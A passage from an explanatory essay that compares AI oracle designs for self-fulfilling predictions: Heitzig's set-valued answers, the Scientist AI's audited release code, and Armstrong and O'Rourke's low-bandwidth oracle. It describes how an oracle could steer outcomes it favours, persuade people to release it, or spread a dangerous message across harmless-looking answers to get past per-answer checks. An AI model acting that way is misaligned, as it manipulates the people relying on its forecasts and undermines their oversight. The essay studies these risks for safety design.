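This is the self-confirming prediction again, with f(p) = p. The existence proofs of 1954 use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and a graph can show the idea for a single probability. The curve plots the true probability f(p) against the announced probability p, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The curve can't lie below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, because every probability is between 0 and 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the probability announced at that point is the true one.

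The proof doesn't stop the curve from meeting the diagonal more than once. In Heitzig's example, the founder's investors react to a forecast p in such a way that the true probability of success becomes

f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)

Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes that forecast come true, but 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announced 0.79 and then kept correcting itself, its forecasts would fall to 0.1, while from 0.81 they would rise to 0.9.

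Scoring the oracle for accuracy doesn't settle which of these it should announce. Under the quadratic score, announcing 0.1 or 0.9 scores −0.09 on average and announcing 0.8 scores −0.16, so the best two are tied. The oracle can do better still by announcing 0 or 1, which makes the true probability 0.05 or 0.95 and gives an expected score of −0.05 either way. This is the same incentive to make the world predictable, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that it arises even in a model that cares only about its current prediction. In the founder's case, the oracle scores equally well by making failure or success nearly certain, so any slight preference could decide which it brings about.

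Heitzig sees no reason to remove an oracle's influence, since people consult it to be influenced by what it tells them. Heitzig worries about the choice of answer, because the question gives no grounds for picking 0.1 over 0.9, and a capable system could learn to use whatever freedom it has to bring about outcomes it happens to favour.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig's solution is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities, C, instead of a single one. Let f(C) be the probability of success once people have read that set.

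Requiring only that f(C) be one of the values in C is too weak. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass this test and have no value in common, so there is no smallest acceptable set and the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also passes, but it gives the founder no information. The test also doesn't account for what people do with a set once they have it. An investor who hears "10% or 90%" may well act as if the oracle had said 90%.

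So Heitzig considers every part of C that a reader might settle on, and collects the reactions to all of them:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C}

The oracle must report a set of probabilities C for which F(C) = C, which means that C contains exactly the probabilities that result from the possible ways of reading it. If several sets qualify, the oracle reports the smallest.

A smallest one always exists, by a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955. The argument is short:

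1. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C can only enlarge F(C).
2. Call a set "sealed" if the reaction to every part of it lies inside it. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so there is at least one sealed set.
3. Let M be the overlap of all the sealed sets. A part of M is also a part of every sealed set, so the reaction to it lies in all of them, and hence in M. M is therefore sealed too.
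4. Since F(M) lies inside M, step 1 implies that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). That makes F(M) sealed, so M must lie inside F(M), and the two are equal.

Any other set with F(C) = C is sealed and so contains M. M always includes f(∅), the outcome expected if the oracle declines to answer, because the empty set counts as a part of every set. Heitzig calls this outcome the no-information baseline.

The argument holds even if f has jumps. For example, the earlier event happens only if the forecast is below 50%, so no single forecast of it comes true. If the event would happen without a forecast, the smallest set must contain 1. Announcing 1 prevents the event, so the set must also contain 0, and the oracle's answer is {0, 1}. This answer is correct but doesn't help anyone decide whether to evacuate.

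If a question isn't performative, the set contains only one number. For example, the probability of an eclipse is the same whatever the oracle announces, so F(C) contains only that probability for every C, and the oracle reports it. A counterfactual oracle would give the same answer.

### From the unread forecast to a self-confirming one

A set with gaps is awkward to report, so for simple questions Heitzig restricts the answers to intervals. Two assumptions then make the answer easy to find. The first is that the outcome changes smoothly with a single forecast and never falls as the forecast rises. The second is that the reaction to an announced range always lies within the span of reactions to the individual values in it. Under these assumptions, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the self-confirming prediction found by starting at the baseline and applying f repeatedly.

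The invented company with f(o) = 4.2 + 0.6o meets both assumptions if people react to a range as they would to its midpoint. (The theorem is about probabilities, but one can rescale a profit between 0 and 20 to run from 0 to 1.) The baseline is 6, and applying f repeatedly leads to 10.5, so the oracle answers "6 to 10.5". To check this, one can take any range inside that interval. Its midpoint lies between 6 and 10.5, so the resulting profit lies between 7.8 and 10.5. Adding the baseline of 6 and filling the gap gives the same interval back. People who take the announcement as it stands react to its midpoint, 8.25, and the company earns 9.15.

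The ends of the interval are therefore the counterfactual oracle's answer and the forecast that the two labs' oracles reached by predicting each other.

The unread forecast seems a little out of place here, since Heitzig objects that counterfactual answers describe the wrong world. However people read "6 to 10.5", profit can fall below 7.8 only if everybody ignores the answer, which the company's investors are unlikely to do. But the unread forecast can't simply be dropped. If the oracle announced "7.8 to 10.5" instead, profits below 8.88 would become impossible, and repeated trimming would leave only 10.5. For this company that might be fine. In the startup's case it would leave a single self-confirming prediction, and the unread forecast would have determined which one.

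Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of success if nobody reads a forecast, and people again react to the midpoint of a range. Applying f repeatedly gives 31%, 23% and so on, down to 10%, so the answer is "10% to 40%". People's reaction to this answer changes the probability to roughly 18%. A founder who would continue only if her chances were better than even can stop after reading the answer, because the whole range is below 50%.

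The answer is less helpful when the baseline is near the precarious value. A baseline of 79% gives an interval from 10% to 79%, which is almost useless, while a baseline of 81% gives a precise interval from 81% to 90%. The oracle would therefore have to estimate the baseline extremely well in this region.

The interval from 10% to 40% also leaves out 90%, although announcing 90% would make it come true. Heitzig defends this by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline would never reach 90%. The oracle could instead report the smallest qualifying set that contains the baseline and every self-confirming prediction, which here is 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. Somebody still has to choose, but the designers can do so before anyone asks about a particular startup.

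### Where the set-valued answer runs into trouble

The assumptions behind the tidy interval may fail in practice. In Heitzig's version of the startup story, a wide range unsettles the founder and lowers her chances towards 40%, which breaks the second assumption. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set then includes every value from 10% to about 26%, followed by isolated points up to 40%. Such a set would be hard to explain to an investor because it treats 40% as possible but not 39%.

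Finding the set can also take a lot of computation. A set of 20 values has 1,048,576 subsets, and the oracle needs to estimate how people would react to each. Using intervals avoids most of this work when the two assumptions hold, because the oracle only needs to apply f to one number at a time. For answers about several quantities at once, Heitzig proves that a finite list of shapes can approximate every convex answer as closely as one likes. The search is therefore sure to stop, though each step may still take a lot of computation.

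The bigger difficulty is knowing f at all. Heitzig proposes one network that predicts reactions to hypothetical reports and a separate search that uses its predictions to find the set. The designers score the network only for accuracy, and no training signal may pass back through the search, so training does not reward the network for steering the choice. But its estimates for reports that nobody has read are extrapolations, and an error in them can move the far end of the interval substantially. If the company's true reaction were 0.7 per unit of forecast rather than 0.6, with the same profit at a forecast of 6, the self-confirming prediction would be 12 instead of 10.5.

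### Which counterfactual questions the Scientist AI papers propose

Heitzig presents the set-valued answer as an alternative to counterfactual questions, and credits those questions to two papers from the Scientist AI programme. The papers differ from Heitzig's description in ways that matter for the wrong-world objection.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about bounding the risk of an AI agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence equally well, and assume that one of the experts is right. If even the most pessimistic member thinks an action is safe enough, it is. They tested a version of this rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes when it pays out too much. At its most cautious settings, the rule prevented nearly all explosions, but it also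 rejected almost every action, so the player won very little.

The question Heitzig has in mind appears in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper from the same programme. The paper proposes asking how likely an event would be if the AI's output had no influence on reality, for instance because somebody immediately deleted it. This is Armstrong's question without the erasures, and the paper cites his work with O'Rourke. The paper also adds two precautions. The imagined situation must not contradict the system's training data, because the probability would then be undefined and any answer could pass as correct. And a second copy of the system can assess whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm, without changing that answer. The wrong-world objection does apply to this proposal.

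In the other paper that Heitzig names, Fornasiere and colleagues propose a quite different question. During training, they would ask the system how probable an event would be "if you were to output q as the answer to this query", for various values of q. This question is counterfactual only in that the system might not answer q. People do read the answer in the situation it describes. For the startup, the system would estimate 10% for q = 10%, 31% for q = 40%, and 90% for q = 90%. Together, such estimates form the reaction function, which Heitzig's method also needs.

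A system that knows the reaction function still has to choose among three forecasts that would come true. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the least committal prediction about the future. If that means the prediction that leaves the outcome most uncertain, the startup's forecast would be 80%. Unlike the other two, this forecast would not hold up under repeated correction if people's reactions differed slightly from what the system expected.

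### A predictor with separate code for choosing

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit behind the programme, announced a fuller version of the design in July, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Its system has one part that predicts and another that decides what to release.

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to learn from a fixed collection of records. Each record states either something that somebody measured or proved, or the fact that a source made a claim. The predictor has to estimate how probable statements are given those records. Training must not reward, penalise or select it for anything its answers cause. If an announced forecast leads to a crash, a record of the crash may enter a later, larger collection, but it can't affect the training run that produced the forecast. A counterfactual oracle needs erasures because its reward depends on outcomes, whereas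 the outcomes of this predictor's answers never feed back to it.

The predictor still has to foresee how people will react. It does this by treating the announcement as an intervention and estimating

Q(B | A, do(answer = q))

where Q stands for the predictor's probability. Announcing 90% for the startup can change the estimate of how much money investors will offer next month, but not the estimate of how good the product already is. Bengio and colleagues suggest that designers could set up small, harmless cases in which forecasts influence outcomes and put the results into the records, so that the predictor has something to learn from.

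This also lets people ask about their own options. No single forecast of the flood loss would come true for the mayor, but the predictor could estimate the loss for each action: 3 million if the town stays put and 0.6 million if it evacuates. Both estimates remain correct after the mayor reads them. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Scientist AI can estimate the loss under evacuation without anyone promising to evacuate after some erasures. But that estimate depends on its records of evacuations and is not tested by any erasure.

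### Who decides which forecast comes true

When people want one number for what will happen, separate code looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(B | A, do(answer = q))

If no such answer exists, the code can release one that comes close. If several exist, it has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm, so the choice can take predicted consequences into account.

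The code can also withhold an answer. The designers name a harmful event H, and the system gives no forecast if releasing q would raise the log-odds of H by a set amount α or more, compared with releasing nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).)

The newspaper's bank-run example, with its three self-confirming forecasts and a 30% chance of a run if the paper prints nothing, shows how this would work. Suppose H is a run on the bank and α is 1:

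| Forecast | Chance of a run | Change in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −1.35 | May be released |
| 60% | 60% | +1.25 | Withheld |
| 90% | 90% | +3.04 | Withheld |

The code therefore releases "10%", which is accurate and makes the run less likely. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 30% would lower the chance of a run only to about 25%. The Scientist AI's answer is better for depositors because it is more accurate and lowers that chance further, provided that its estimates of their reactions are correct.

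It is harder to say what the code should do for the startup. Investors lose money if they back a company that fails, and the founder loses money if a pessimistic forecast scares them away. A rival firm might count the startup's success as the harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of H to people and acknowledge that getting it right is a very difficult normative question. Their design moves the decision about which forecast comes true from the predictor to whoever writes and audits the criteria. That is better than leaving the decision to a hidden preference in the predictor, but it gives those people considerable power over share prices, elections and banks.

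Checking one answer at a time can also miss harm that builds up. If increases in the log-odds of harm added together, ten answers that each raised them by 0.4 would all pass the test above, but together would raise a 1% chance of harm to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a further assumption about the total effect of all the releases. They also take for granted that silence is the cautious option, but it isn't when a town needs a flood warning.

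### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle is Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal. People always read its answers, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. A list of permitted answers keeps it safe, because none of them could persuade anyone to release it. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter messages.

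To find out which of 20 companies' shares will do best next week, people would give the oracle a list of their names. It names one, people trade on the answer, and at the end of the week the oracle receives

R = (20 − r)/19

where r is the rank of the company it named. First place earns 1, third place about 0.89 and last place 0. The ranking includes the effect of the announcement, so an investor who buys the named shares is acting on a forecast about the actual world.

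Other questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious score. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding both the project the oracle names and one drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle for how much better the named project turns out to be. Donors pay for the random project every time, which adds $200,000 to each question if a project costs that much, compared with an average of $4,000 for the tests promised to a counterfactual oracle. In return, every question provides a training example, and the result includes any effect that being named had on the project.

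The list limits how much the oracle can tell people, but it doesn't determine which of the permitted outcomes the oracle brings about. If the startup's list has only 10%, 80% and 90%, then 10% and 90% are still tied as the oracle's best answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. People could leave unwelcome predictions off the list, but then the oracle couldn't give those predictions even when they were true.

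Questions that need long answers are also a problem. Choosing one of 1,024 companies, for example, takes 10 bits of information. If people trust only messages of up to 5 bits, they might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Neither half can be scored alone, because half of a company's code number isn't right or wrong. Both oracles therefore wait for the same outcome, and each could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the method safe only when people can check each part and end that oracle's episode before asking for the next. A single oracle must also not optimize for rewards from later questions, or it could spread a dangerous message over a series of harmless-looking answers.

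### The four designs compared

For a startup with a 40% chance of success when nobody reads a forecast, the counterfactual oracle answers 40%, and the set-valued oracle answers 10% to 40%. The Scientist AI answers 10%, 80% or 90%, whichever best meets its audited criteria, or gives no answer. A low-bandwidth oracle whose list of possible answers is 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% answers 0% or 100%.

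| Design | World the answer concerns | Who chooses among answers | What the reader can do with it | What safety rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The erasure world | Nobody, because one forecast is best | Treat it as the result if nobody responds, and estimate the effect of responding | Rewards only for hidden answers, an unpredictable draw and no leaks |
| Set-valued oracle | The actual world, with the unread forecast included | A rule that the designers fix in advance | Act if every value in the set favours the same choice | A rule that leaves the oracle no choice, and a network scored only for accuracy |
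| Scientist AI | The actual world after the answer's release | Separate, audited code, which can also withhold answers | Take the number at face value, or compare forecasts for different actions | Training without rewards for consequences, and a sound definition of harm |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | The actual world after people read the answer | The oracle, from a list that people write | Follow the recommendation, with no reasons attached | A list without dangerous answers, and no interest in later episodes |

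The set-valued oracle and the Scientist AI both need estimates of how people would react to answers they have not seen. The low-bandwidth oracle can learn about these reactions by trying answers out, at the risk of causing what it predicts. Only the counterfactual oracle needs no knowledge of how people react to its answers, and its readers have to work out those reactions themselves.

Two of the rival designs still use the unread world. Heitzig's oracle uses it for one end of its interval, and the Scientist AI compares the harm from releasing an answer with the harm from releasing none. Occasional random erasures would let designers measure what happens in that world instead of estimating it. The measurement would suit Heitzig's oracle, which never has to refuse an answer, but would be misleading for a system that withholds alarming forecasts. Suppose 2% of a bank's forecasts are alarming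 and the system withholds them all, while random erasures hide 1% of the rest. About two thirds of blank screens then mean bad news, and depositors who know this may start a run when they see one.
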